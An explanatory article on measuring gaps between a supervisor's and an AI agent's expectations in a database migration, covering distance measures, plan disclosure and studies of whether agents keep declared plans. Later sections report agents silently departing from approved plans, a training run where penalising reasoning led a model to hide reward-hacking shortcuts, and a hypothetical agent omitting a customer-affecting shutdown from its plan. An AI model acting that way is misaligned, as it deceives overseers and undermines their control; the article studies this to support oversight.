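Before the migration began, the supervisor gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 to a clean finish, an interruption and a missed deadline. The agent gave 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. An evaluator can calculate a single distance from those six numbers in several ways, and the choice of measure affects which disagreements count as bigger.

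### Two distances for the same forecasts

To get the total variation distance, the evaluator adds up the absolute differences and halves the total:

TV = ½ (|0.60 − 0.85| + |0.10 − 0.05| + |0.30 − 0.10|) = 0.25

The distance runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts that share no possible outcomes. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for a clean finish.

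Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each forecast with the average of the two, m, which is (0.725, 0.075, 0.20) here. For each forecast, the evaluator multiplies every probability by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the average, and adds up the results. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the average:

KL(p‖m) = Σ p ln(p/m)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average of the two distributions is 0.0369 for the supervisor and 0.0456 for the agent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these two values, about 0.041 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or 0.059 bits (the unit for base 2). Its maximum is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

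The evaluator could calculate the KL divergence directly between the supervisor's and the agent's forecasts, but it would be infinite if one of them gave a probability of 0 to something the other thought possible. It also depends on whose forecast comes first in the formula. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives these reasons for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence.

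The Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive than total variation distance to disagreements about rare events. If the supervisor gives data loss a probability of 0.051 and the agent gives it 0.001, the total variation distance is 0.05, the same as if they gave 0.50 and 0.45. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly 13 times as large for the first pair as for the second. Like the logarithmic score, it therefore suits rare but serious risks better than total variation does.

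Published values are easy to misread because they use different scales. Some researchers report nats and others bits, and *AdaSD* (2025), a method for speeding up language models, uses the square root, which has the mathematical properties of a true distance. The same pair of forecasts could therefore appear as 0.041 in nats, 0.059 in bits, or 0.24 as the square root of the value in bits.

### When the outcomes have an order

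Neither measure depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the agent is sure that the migration will finish between 6 and 7 pm, and the supervisor is sure it will finish between 7 and 8. The total variation distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if the supervisor were sure of a finish between 10 and 11.

Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring the average distance that probability has to move to turn one forecast into the other. It is one hour in the first case and four hours in the second. Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill (2021) used it in *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts* to study how much professional forecasters disagreed about euro area inflation and growth. They chose it because it stays informative when forecasts don't overlap.

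There is a simple formula for two bell-shaped forecasts, using a version of the measure that squares the distances before averaging. If the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂:

W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

Suppose the supervisor expects a finish at 7:10 with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the agent expects 6:30 with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The means differ by 40 minutes and the standard deviations by 30, so the distance is 50 minutes. Comparing only the two best guesses would miss that the agent is much more certain.

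The Wasserstein distance doesn't suit the original question about the migration, because "no finish by 6 pm" has no upper limit. The supervisor puts 0.20 more probability on that outcome than the agent does. If the evaluator treats every late finish as 7 pm and every other finish as 6 pm, the distance is 12 minutes. If the evaluator treats late finishes as midnight instead, it is 72 minutes. Cumings-Menon and colleagues had the same problem with the open-ended top and bottom bands in their survey, and assumed these were as wide as the others. It would be better to ask both parties about several bands of finishing times.

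### When a small gap changes the decision

Suppose an interruption would cost 100, in whatever units the company likes. A colleague could stand by at a cost of 7 and would prevent the whole loss. These are the expected costs:

| | Colleague stands by | Nobody stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's forecast (0.10) | 7 | 10 |
| Agent's forecast (0.05) | 7 | 5 |

The colleague should stand by based on the supervisor's forecast, but go home based on the agent's, even though the two forecasts of an interruption differ by only 0.05, the smallest of the three gaps. The gap of 0.25 on a clean finish doesn't affect this decision.

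In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain the rule, which comes from weather forecasting. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. The threshold here is 7/100, or 0.07, which lies between the two forecasts. If the colleague could prevent only half the loss, the threshold would be 0.14. Neither forecast would then justify the expense, so the disagreement would have no practical effect.

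Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, turn this idea into a family of distances, which they call H-divergences. For the version closest to Jensen-Shannon, the evaluator finds the lowest expected cost under each forecast (7 and 5) and under the average forecast (also 7, since an interruption then has a probability of 0.075). The divergence is the third figure minus the mean of the first two:

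7 − (7 + 5)/2 = 1

This distance is above zero only when the two forecasts have no best action in common. In this example, that happens when the colleague costs between 5 and 10. If the action is to state a forecast and the loss is the logarithmic score, the distance is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence.

To use this measure, an evaluator needs a specific decision and an agreed rating of how bad each possible outcome would be. The supervisor and the agent may rate the outcomes differently, so the evaluator should apply the supervisor's ratings to both forecasts to find out whether the forecasts alone would change the decision.

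Total variation is a reasonable default when nobody knows what the forecasts will be used for. Two people who follow the cost-loss rule will act differently only if the threshold falls between their probabilities. The gap between their probabilities is therefore the share of possible thresholds at which they would act differently, which is 5% for an interruption and 25% for a clean finish. But many safety precautions are a small burden compared with the losses they prevent, so their thresholds are low, and small gaps between small probabilities matter more than their size suggests.

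### Comparing sequences of actions

The supervisor and the agent can also each write down the steps they expect the agent to take:

- Supervisor: copy the records, rebuild the indexes, run the final checks, take the database offline to switch servers
- Agent: take the database offline, copy the records, rebuild the indexes, run the final checks

The step overlap is the number of steps in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 4/4, a perfect match, although the agent's plan would lock customers out for hours. Kendall's tau reflects the difference in order. Three of the six pairs of steps are in the same order in both lists and three are reversed, so tau is 0. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. Here it is 2, because the evaluator has to delete the offline step from the end of the supervisor's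 list and insert it at the beginning.

None of these measures takes account of what the steps do. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) combines step overlap with two measures that do. One compares causal links, in which one step produces something that the next one needs. The other compares the state of the world after each step. After step one of the migration, the supervisor expects the records to be on the new server and customers to be able to log in. Neither is true under the agent's plan, so the distance is 1. The distances after the next three steps are 0.67, 0.50 and 0, and the average over all four is 0.54.

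Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether such distances match what people find surprising. Twenty licensed drivers watched a simulated autonomous car and marked each of its actions as explicable or not. In one plan, the car changed lanes and then turned on its indicator. This plan has the same steps as one that signals first, so their step overlap is perfect. A model that combined the three distances accounted for 90% of the variation in the drivers' scores, and 75% in a similar study of a delivery robot. This kind of model can fit its training data very closely, so it would probably account for less of the variation in new plans. A simple linear model accounted for 54% and 31%, which suggests that the scores aren't just a weighted sum of the distances.

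Their method also allows for several acceptable plans by comparing the agent's plan with the closest expected one. If a supervisor doesn't mind whether the indexes or the user accounts come first, neither order counts as a disagreement.

Plans that branch are harder to compare. Suppose both parties think there is a 0.30 chance that the copying will be running late at 5:40. If it is late, the supervisor expects the agent to ask her what to do, whereas the agent expects to take the database offline. Their plans are identical if it is on time. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole sequence is a moderate 0.30, but they disagree completely about what the agent will do if the copying runs late. The evaluator should therefore report the distance on each important branch as well as the total.

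### Matching two lists of risks

With lists of risks, someone first has to decide which entries describe the same risk. The supervisor might write "network trouble" where the agent writes "copy job times out". If the supervisor lists five risks, the agent lists eight and three of them match, the overlap is 3 of 10 distinct risks, or 30%. Counting one more pair as a match would make it 4 of 9, or 44%.

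Experts often disagree about such judgements. In a check of *LITMUS* (2026), a system that maps the risks of proposed uses of AI, experts answered questions such as whether a text was relevant to a given risk scenario. Pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average. Evaluators can have a language model do the matching, but it may overstate the overlap. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a person rechecked six of a model's scores for how much experts' answers overlapped and gave a lower score in five cases.

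The most thorough example of list matching comes from peer review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and compared its comments with human reviewers' comments. A program extracted the points from each review and matched those with the same meaning. When people checked the matches, the program had an F1 score of 82.4%, a measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones.

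About 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given reviewer's comments, compared with about 29% overlap between two human reviewers. GPT-4 raised 11% of the points made by only one reviewer and 32% of those made by three or more. So an agent's list may cover the obvious risks well but miss one that only this supervisor would think of.

### How much distance is normal?

A distance of 0.25 means little unless the evaluator knows how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent through 20 rehearsals, counts how many end in each outcome, and then repeats the exercise with the same agent. If the true probabilities of the three outcomes are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the distance between the two sets of counts will still average about 0.11.

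A permutation test checks whether the distance could be due to chance. The evaluator pools the results, shuffles the labels showing which set each came from and recalculates the distance, repeating the process thousands of times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used 20,000 shuffles per comparison to test whether models changed their answers under group pressure. When the agent states probabilities directly, the evaluator can instead measure the distances between the answers of several copies of the agent.

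The distance between the agent's forecast and the supervisor's can also be compared with the distance between two people's forecasts. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how people and language models labelled passages from the debates. The total variation distance was 0.49 between the combined models and the people, 0.45 between two groups of people, and 0.75 for randomised labels. The models therefore differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other. Similarly, if the supervisor's most experienced colleague gives a forecast that is 0.20 from hers, the agent's distance of 0.25 is not unusual.

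A generic answer could also match the supervisor well. Liang and colleagues tested for this by comparing GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of other papers from the same journal and category. The overlap fell from 31% to 0.4%, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating advice that suits any paper. An evaluator could compare the supervisor's risks with a list the agent wrote for a different migration. If the overlap is just as high, the agent may be listing the same risks every time. For forecasts, the baseline should be the company's usual rates. If 60% of past migrations finished cleanly, 10% had an interruption and 30% were late, anyone who quoted those figures would match the supervisor exactly without knowing anything about this database.

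Noise also limits how high a correlation can go. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get, given how unreliable the data are. Suppose the supervisor and the agent each rate 50 risks twice, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64 for the supervisor and 0.81 for the agent. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the highest correlation to expect between two such noisy sources:

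r_max ≈ √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72

An observed correlation of 0.60 would then be 83% of what was possible, which is much closer agreement than it first seems.

Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling by making the ratings more reliable. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in language, estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would require about 14 raters per item, or 25 to 29 when people rated items in context. But the agent has to work with one particular supervisor, and an average across supervisors would not measure her expectations, so the evaluator would do better to ask her more questions.

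Two sets of expectations can also be highly correlated even though one is consistently higher than the other. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior security experts on 18 questions. The models' ratings broadly followed the same pattern as the experts' but were consistently lower. If an agent's probabilities are all half the supervisor's, the correlation is perfect, yet the two may disagree about which precautions are worth taking.

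### Lasting drift and passing differences

The distance between the supervisor's and the agent's expectations will usually shrink as 6 pm approaches, because by 5:55 both can see whether the migration is nearly done. That doesn't mean they understand each other any better, so the evaluator should compare distances measured at the same stage of different migrations.

One party's forecasts may also fluctuate without changing much overall. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) simulated two forecasters that were equally accurate over 10,000 periods. One changed its forecasts more from one step to the next, but both changed equally from the first forecast to the last. If an agent's forecasts fluctuate like the first forecaster's, its distance from the supervisor will depend on when the evaluator asks.

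To separate lasting drift from such passing differences, the evaluator can measure the distance at 3, 4 and 5 pm in each of a series of migrations and fit an equation:

distance = a + b × (number of the migration) + c × (hours since the start)

If b is 0.01, the two sets of expectations are moving apart by 0.01 per migration, whatever the time of day. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* used this kind of regression to separate changes between sessions from changes within them, though it measured distances between patterns of brain activity. With an agent, the change may also be sudden. Lou and colleagues note that a model update, a new system prompt, more tools or accumulated memory can change how the "same" agent behaves from one job to the next, so the evaluator should also record the dates of these changes.

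### Finding discrepancies in what people say

A single distance doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sort discrepancies between teammates into four types, which could look like this in the migration:

- Belief contradiction: the supervisor thinks customers can log in, and the agent thinks they can't.
- Omission: the agent knows that a table is locked, and the supervisor doesn't.
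- False belief: the supervisor thinks the copying has finished, but the server log shows that it hasn't.
- Unsupported belief: the agent expects a backup at 5 pm, and nothing available confirms or rules it out.

In one study, 20 pairs of people played a video game. A spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could see only a short distance, while a photographer had better binoculars but no descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model went through the transcripts, updated its record of what each player believed and flagged 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per team. Most were omissions, and false or unsupported beliefs were rare.

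The average number of discrepancies in a team's first three levels correlated at 0.56 with the number in its fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean some teams always have more discrepancies than others. To check the method, they also compared the scores of two teams. The team with fewer discrepancies identified more of the targets (8 points out of 19, against 5), but two teams are far too few to establish a link.

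Omissions are the least certain category, because the method infers them from what people say and what someone in their role should know. It could count a supervisor as unaware of the locked table when she has noticed it but hasn't mentioned it. An evaluator should ask her before recording an omission.

In *A Prototype Algorithm for Epistemic-Qualitative Reasoning Simulation*, Liza (University of East Anglia) takes a more formal approach to what she calls epistemic divergence. A person and an AI system share a goal, C. The person believes that action A causes C, and the system believes that action B does. Neither can change its mind, so the person does A and the system does B. Liza defines risk as high whenever their actions differ, so her theorem that the risk is high follows almost directly from the definition. A four-step simulation, which involves no real people or AI systems, necessarily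 gives the same result each time.

The definition also leaves out the outcome. The risk still counts as high if A and B would both achieve the goal, and it counts as low if both parties choose the same disastrous action. Like the distances above, the definition therefore misses shared mistakes.

### Which measures have researchers tried on people and AI systems?

Researchers have used several of these measures to compare people with language models, as in the study of German debates. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) used Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance to compare how people and models labelled emotions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had language models play security experts and estimate the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. Their estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average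 and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts did, so their agreement with each other was poor evidence that they were right. Liang and colleagues tested list matching on thousands of real reviews.

In all of these studies, though, the model labelled texts, estimated risks or wrote comments, rather than forecasting its own work while its supervisor forecast the same work. Cumings-Menon and colleagues measured disagreement among human forecasters, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied pairs of people, and Zhao and colleagues tested H-divergences on datasets. Nobody seems to have calculated any of these distances for a supervisor and an agent during a shared task. Kulkarni and colleagues came closest, since they had people judge the actions of an autonomous car and a robot. But they took the expected plans from majority answers to a questionnaire or from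 an expert's assumptions, so the distances didn't measure what any one person expected.

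## Do agents carry out the plans they disclose?

The supervisor can guess less by asking the agent for its plan before it starts. Suppose the agent writes that it will copy the records, rebuild the indexes, run the final checks and then take the database offline to switch servers. She expected the same steps in the same order, so every distance between the two lists is zero, and she approves the plan and moves on to other work. That is wise only if the agent follows its plan, and experiments suggest that agents often fail to follow the plans they disclose.

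### What an agent can disclose

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information an agent could give its supervisor into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the levels, and the migration examples here are invented:

| SAT level | What the agent discloses | In the migration |
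|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "I'm copying the records. Next I'll rebuild the indexes." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it is working under | "I'm copying one table at a time because the old disk is slow." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and how uncertain it is | "Copying should end between 5:10 and 5:50. There's a 10% chance I'll miss the deadline." |

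The SAT levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. But her levels build on each other, whereas an agent can provide any SAT level without the others. Many agents list steps without giving a forecast.

Reasons are useful partly because the supervisor can correct them. Suppose the agent writes that if the copying runs late, it will take the database offline at 5:40 because the 6 pm deadline is fixed. The supervisor can reply that the deadline can slip. A list of steps without reasons wouldn't have shown her the agent's misunderstanding.

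The human can check a level 1 disclosure against the server log. Checking level 3 takes many migrations and a scoring rule, and agents' forecasts of their own success need separate testing. Level 2 is the hardest to check because the log records the agent's actions but not its reasons for them.

Coding agents already disclose plans in ordinary use. Claude Code and Cursor, for example, have a plan mode in which the agent can read files and ask questions but doesn't change the code. It then shows the user a written plan and waits for approval. These plans mostly contain steps and some reasons, so a user who wants probabilities will usually have to ask for them. Approval lets the agent start, but the agent can normally still depart from the plan.

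### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

An agent's behaviour can also reveal what it is going to do. Researchers who study automated planning use three terms for this:

- **Explicable** behaviour is what the observer would expect from the agent, given the observer's model of it.
- **Predictable** behaviour lets an observer who knows the goal, and has perhaps seen the first few steps, foresee the rest.
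- **Legible** behaviour lets the observer work out the goal from the actions alone.

An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. The supervisor expects the agent to start by copying tables, but a colleague who doesn't know about the migration couldn't tell whether it was making a backup or moving the database. If the agent instead began by creating customer accounts on the new server, its goal would be obvious, so its behaviour would be legible but not very predictable. And if the supervisor would accept the tables in any order, whichever order the agent chooses is explicable, but she can't predict which table comes next.

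Because the supervisor assigned the goal, legibility matters to her mainly for intermediate goals, such as whether the agent is taking the database offline to repair a fault or to save time. Predictability matters more for deciding when to watch the agent. An agent's behaviour can also mislead observers. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023) note in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* that some researchers have designed agents whose actions hide their goals from adversaries, or are clear to friendly observers and confusing to hostile ones.

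### Explaining the difference between two models

If the agent's plan surprises the supervisor, a full account of the agent's reasoning might be long and mostly irrelevant. In model reconciliation, the agent chooses what to explain by comparing its own model of the task with the model the supervisor attributes to it. It then tells her about the differences that make its plan look wrong.

Let A be the agent's model and S the model that the supervisor attributes to the agent. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π under model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The agent's plan is the cheapest under A but not under S. In the standard version, the agent looks for the smallest set of changes, E, all taken from A, for which:

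C(π, S + E) = C*(S + E)

Once she accepts those changes, the agent's plan is also the best one in her model. Suppose she is surprised that the agent plans to copy one table at a time, and the cost is simply the copying time:

| | One table at a time | Two tables at once |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's model (S) | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Agent's model (A) | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |

The agent's model differs from hers in three ways: the old disk slows down badly when two jobs read from it, the customer table has a few more rows than she thinks, and the login monitor has a new address. The agent needs to tell her only about the disk. Her estimate for copying two tables at once then changes to 4 hours, so copying one at a time becomes the quickest plan in her model too.

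The method assumes that the agent knows what the supervisor believes about it, but in practice the agent has to ask or guess. The method also moves her model towards the agent's, even when the agent is wrong. If the disk is fine, a successful explanation leaves them both wrong about it. Zahedi and colleagues' framework allows for this by including the true task as a separate model, which neither party fully knows, and by having information also flow from the person to the agent.

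Agents built on language models pose a further problem, because they can write a plausible explanation about the disk whether or not the disk affected their choice. Traditional planning programs, by contrast, have an explicit model that a researcher can open and compare with someone else's.

### How often do agents follow their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld has 134 simulated household chores, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems to fix. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204 tasks) involve using websites. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B or Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models now available. The researchers generally ran each experiment with three random seeds.

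In the condition most like an ordinary plan mode, the agent chose a type of plan and wrote the steps. It then had the plan in front of it while it worked, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. Afterwards, a program checked the record:

1. It removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action.
2. It matched each remaining step to something the agent had done, using rules written for each set of tasks.
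3. It counted the plan as kept only if every step that it could check had a match, in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent did all this but visited a second countertop on the way, which the rule allows. Skipping the cleaning would have counted as not following the plan. The program didn't check whether an action worked, so a failed attempt to clean the mug could still count as completing that step.

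The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents kept their plans, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 53–92 | 62–73 | 33–48 | 66–85 |
| 4–5 | 37–50 | 25–39 | 13–26 | 59–69 |
| 6–7 | 5–21 | 13–31 | 4–16 | 40–64 |
| 8–10 | 0–1 | 9–13 | 6–21 | 18–52 |
| More than 10 | 0 | 4–11 | 0–4 | 5–33 |
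| **All plans** | 22–27 | 28–45 | 12–25 | 42–68 |

Overall, the figure ranges from 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 68% for DeepSeek on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45%, which leaves out WebArena and Gemma's 12%. Some caution is warranted with the WebArena results because the main text gives 65.6–69.1%, which doesn't match the paper's table. Some figures for long plans also come from very few runs.

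Longer plans are harder to keep under an all-or-nothing rule. An agent with a 90% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, would keep a three-step plan 73% of the time and a nine-step plan 39% of the time. On Mind2Web, the share of plans kept fell from roughly 70% for the shortest plans to about 10% for plans of eight to ten steps, so the rule probably explains only part of the decline. Harder tasks may also have longer plans, and each run had a limit of 24 actions.

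The rule is also only a rough guide to what a person would call following a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%, for a kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). The supervisor and an auditor may therefore also disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan. The supervisor can reduce the ambiguity by asking for steps that leave a clear trace, such as "run the final checks and save the report", instead of "make sure everything works".

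The migration plan has four steps. Agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 13–69% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks, so the supervisor shouldn't treat an approved plan as a reliable forecast. Stronger agents may do better, but she would need to test her agent on migrations to find out.

### What happens when software enforces the plan?

Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent work as its plan required. One carried out a fixed list of steps. Another let the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A third divided the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. The fourth, called search, tried several candidate plans, starting fresh each time, and had a judge pick the best attempt.

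These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed:

| | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44 | 6 | 38 | 46 |
| Plan provided but not enforced | 48 | 4 | 36 | 47 |
| **Plan enforced** | | | | |
| Fixed steps | 56 | 5 | 37 | 37 |
| Revisable steps | 63 | 5 | 40 | 39 |
| Subgoals | 84 | 4 | 44 | 54 |
| Search | 92 | 6 | 40 | 58 |
| Type chosen by the model | 72 | 5 | 42 | 46 |

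In their abstract, Oota and colleagues highlight the improvement from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld. That result is for search, which they identified as the best of the four types after running them all. Search also made an average of 3.3 attempts per task. Running the unplanned agent three times and judging the results closed only part of the gap. A company could use search in rehearsals, but it can't migrate a live database three times and keep the best result.

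The subgoals program is a fairer comparison because it didn't choose among several complete attempts, and it still reached 84% on ALFWorld. But it also organised the work differently, so keeping to the plan doesn't explain the whole gain. The fixed-steps program tests the effect of following the plan more directly. It helped DeepSeek somewhat on ALFWorld, made little difference on SWE-bench and did worse than the unenforced plan on WebArena. For Gemma on ALFWorld, though, it raised success from 15% to 52%. Enforcement seems to help some agents a lot, but making an agent follow its first plan exactly doesn't reliably improve results.

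Enforcing the order doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes, either. On ALFWorld, the agents completed 86–93% of the steps in their fixed plans on average, but completed the whole plan in only 54–73% of tasks. With subgoals, where plans had 10 to 13 steps, they did so in 30–41% of tasks. Plan adherence, the share of announced steps completed, can therefore be high even when the agent never takes the last step, which in the migration might be the switch to the new server.

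Better-looking plans did not reliably lead to success either. An AI judge rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agents then did. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never more than 0.18. Most types of plan had high average ratings, which leaves less room for a strong correlation. Even so, a supervisor can learn little about how a task will go from how well the plan reads.

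### When someone else writes the plan

The agents in that study wrote their own plans. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues instead put plans written by people into the agents' instructions, so their study tests whether agents follow instructions more than whether they do what they announce. They analysed 21,120 attempts by SWE-agent to fix software problems, running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small.

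The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, change the code and check the repair. The other seven settings were:

- no plan
- the standard plan without reproducing the fault
- the standard plan without checking the repair
- extra runs of the project's existing tests
- a summary of the changes at the end
- reproducing the fault after the repair instead of before it
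- the standard plan, with a reminder every five steps

Liu and colleagues scored compliance as the cube root of the product of three numbers. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that appeared in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan.

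Imagine that the migration agent copies the records, rebuilds the indexes and switches servers, but skips the final checks and deletes some old backups, which wasn't in its plan. Coverage is 3/4, order is 3/4 and fidelity is 4/5:

Compliance = (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80)^(1/3) = 0.77

That score looks respectable, even though the supervisor would be furious about the run. As with Kendall's tau, she also needs to know which step the agent skipped and what it added.

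Compliance with the standard plan varied a lot between models. Devstral-small usually followed the phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Even with no plan, the agents followed parts of the standard one, presumably because they had learned a similar routine in training. So a match between plan and actions doesn't prove that the plan guided the agent, and agents may be more likely to skip an unusual step than a routine one. Devstral-small, for example, still tended to reproduce the fault first when its plan put that step after the repair.

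All four models solved fewer problems without the standard plan. Reminders raised every model's success rate, though they improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the others. That fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. A reminder takes little effort, and the supervisor could have the agent reread the approved plan before every major step.

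Agents often did worse with instructions that left out a phase than with no instructions about phases at all. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the instructions left out checking the repair, while DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. Some of DeepSeek-R1's large losses came from formatting errors, as it wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 cases when the reproduction phase was left out. Adding sensible phases could also hurt performance. When DeepSeek-V3 had to run existing tests at the start, the results distracted it.

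Liu and colleagues repeated the work on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average, but the comparison used only 31 problems.

### Sensible departures and silent ones

An agent that sticks to its plan after learning the plan is wrong isn't much use. Liu and colleagues found 31 cases across the four models in which a model consistently solved a problem without the standard plan but not with it. Typically, the plan told the model to reproduce the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the code. Liu and colleagues note that the models may have remembered some of those fixes from training, but still conclude that strict compliance with a plan is neither necessary nor always helpful.

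The supervisor can accept a change of plan and still object to finding out about it afterwards. Suppose the agent discovers at 5:20 that the final checks can't run while customers are making changes. Taking the database offline before the checks may be the right decision, but it cuts customers off for longer than she approved. She may know that a large client is about to place an order, or she may prefer to postpone the checks. If the agent tells her at 5:20 that it plans to take the database offline early, at 5:40, she can still refuse. Oota and colleagues' rule would count this as a broken plan whether or not the agent had told her, so it doesn't measure whether she was told in time, which is what she most needs to know.

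An evaluator could compare the agent's actions with both its original plan and the latest one it had announced. However, an agent that rewrote its plan a second before each action would always be following its latest plan. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, agents that could revise their remaining steps completed every step of every plan. Those plans were shorter than the fixed ones, but the chance to revise them probably helped. The evaluator should also record how much notice each revision gave, because a supervisor can respond to a change announced twenty minutes ahead, whereas one second's notice only makes the log more accurate.

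If the agent announced every change, including each retry of a failed command, the important ones would be hard to notice. She could ask it to get approval for any change that affects customers or can't be undone, and to message her if the expected finish time moves by more than 15 minutes. The agent can handle everything else itself.

### What happens when developers penalise disclosure?

An accident at Google suggests that penalising agents in training for mentioning harmful steps in their plans or reasoning can hide the behaviour without reducing it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

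Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

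In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

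A plan written for a supervisor differs from private reasoning, but similar pressure could affect it. If a company trains its agent on which plans users approve, and users reject plans that take the database offline during the day, the agent may learn to omit the shutdown from its plan but still carry it out. It would be safer to use the server log to penalise unauthorised shutdowns than to penalise the plans that disclose them. If the company instead penalises mismatches between the plan and the log, the agent could learn to write "complete the migration safely", which is compatible with almost anything it might do. An evaluator who scores plan adherence should therefore also check that the plan is specific enough for the agent to fail to follow it.

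## Can agents predict their own success and conduct?

Instead of relying on a plan, the supervisor could ask the agent how likely it is to finish cleanly, and whether it will take the database offline if the copying runs late. Both answers are self-predictions, which are forecasts of the agent's own success or conduct. Researchers have compared many such forecasts with what happened and found that agents are usually too optimistic about their success, and that their predictions about their own conduct mostly apply to any AI agent.

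Forecasts of success can be good in two ways. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the jobs that get an estimate of 0.85 succeed. They discriminate well if the jobs that succeed get higher estimates than the jobs that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure (a tie counts as half). If 60% of migrations finish cleanly and the agent estimates 0.60 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing at random, so the supervisor couldn't use its estimates to decide which migration to watch.

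### Estimates before, during and after the work

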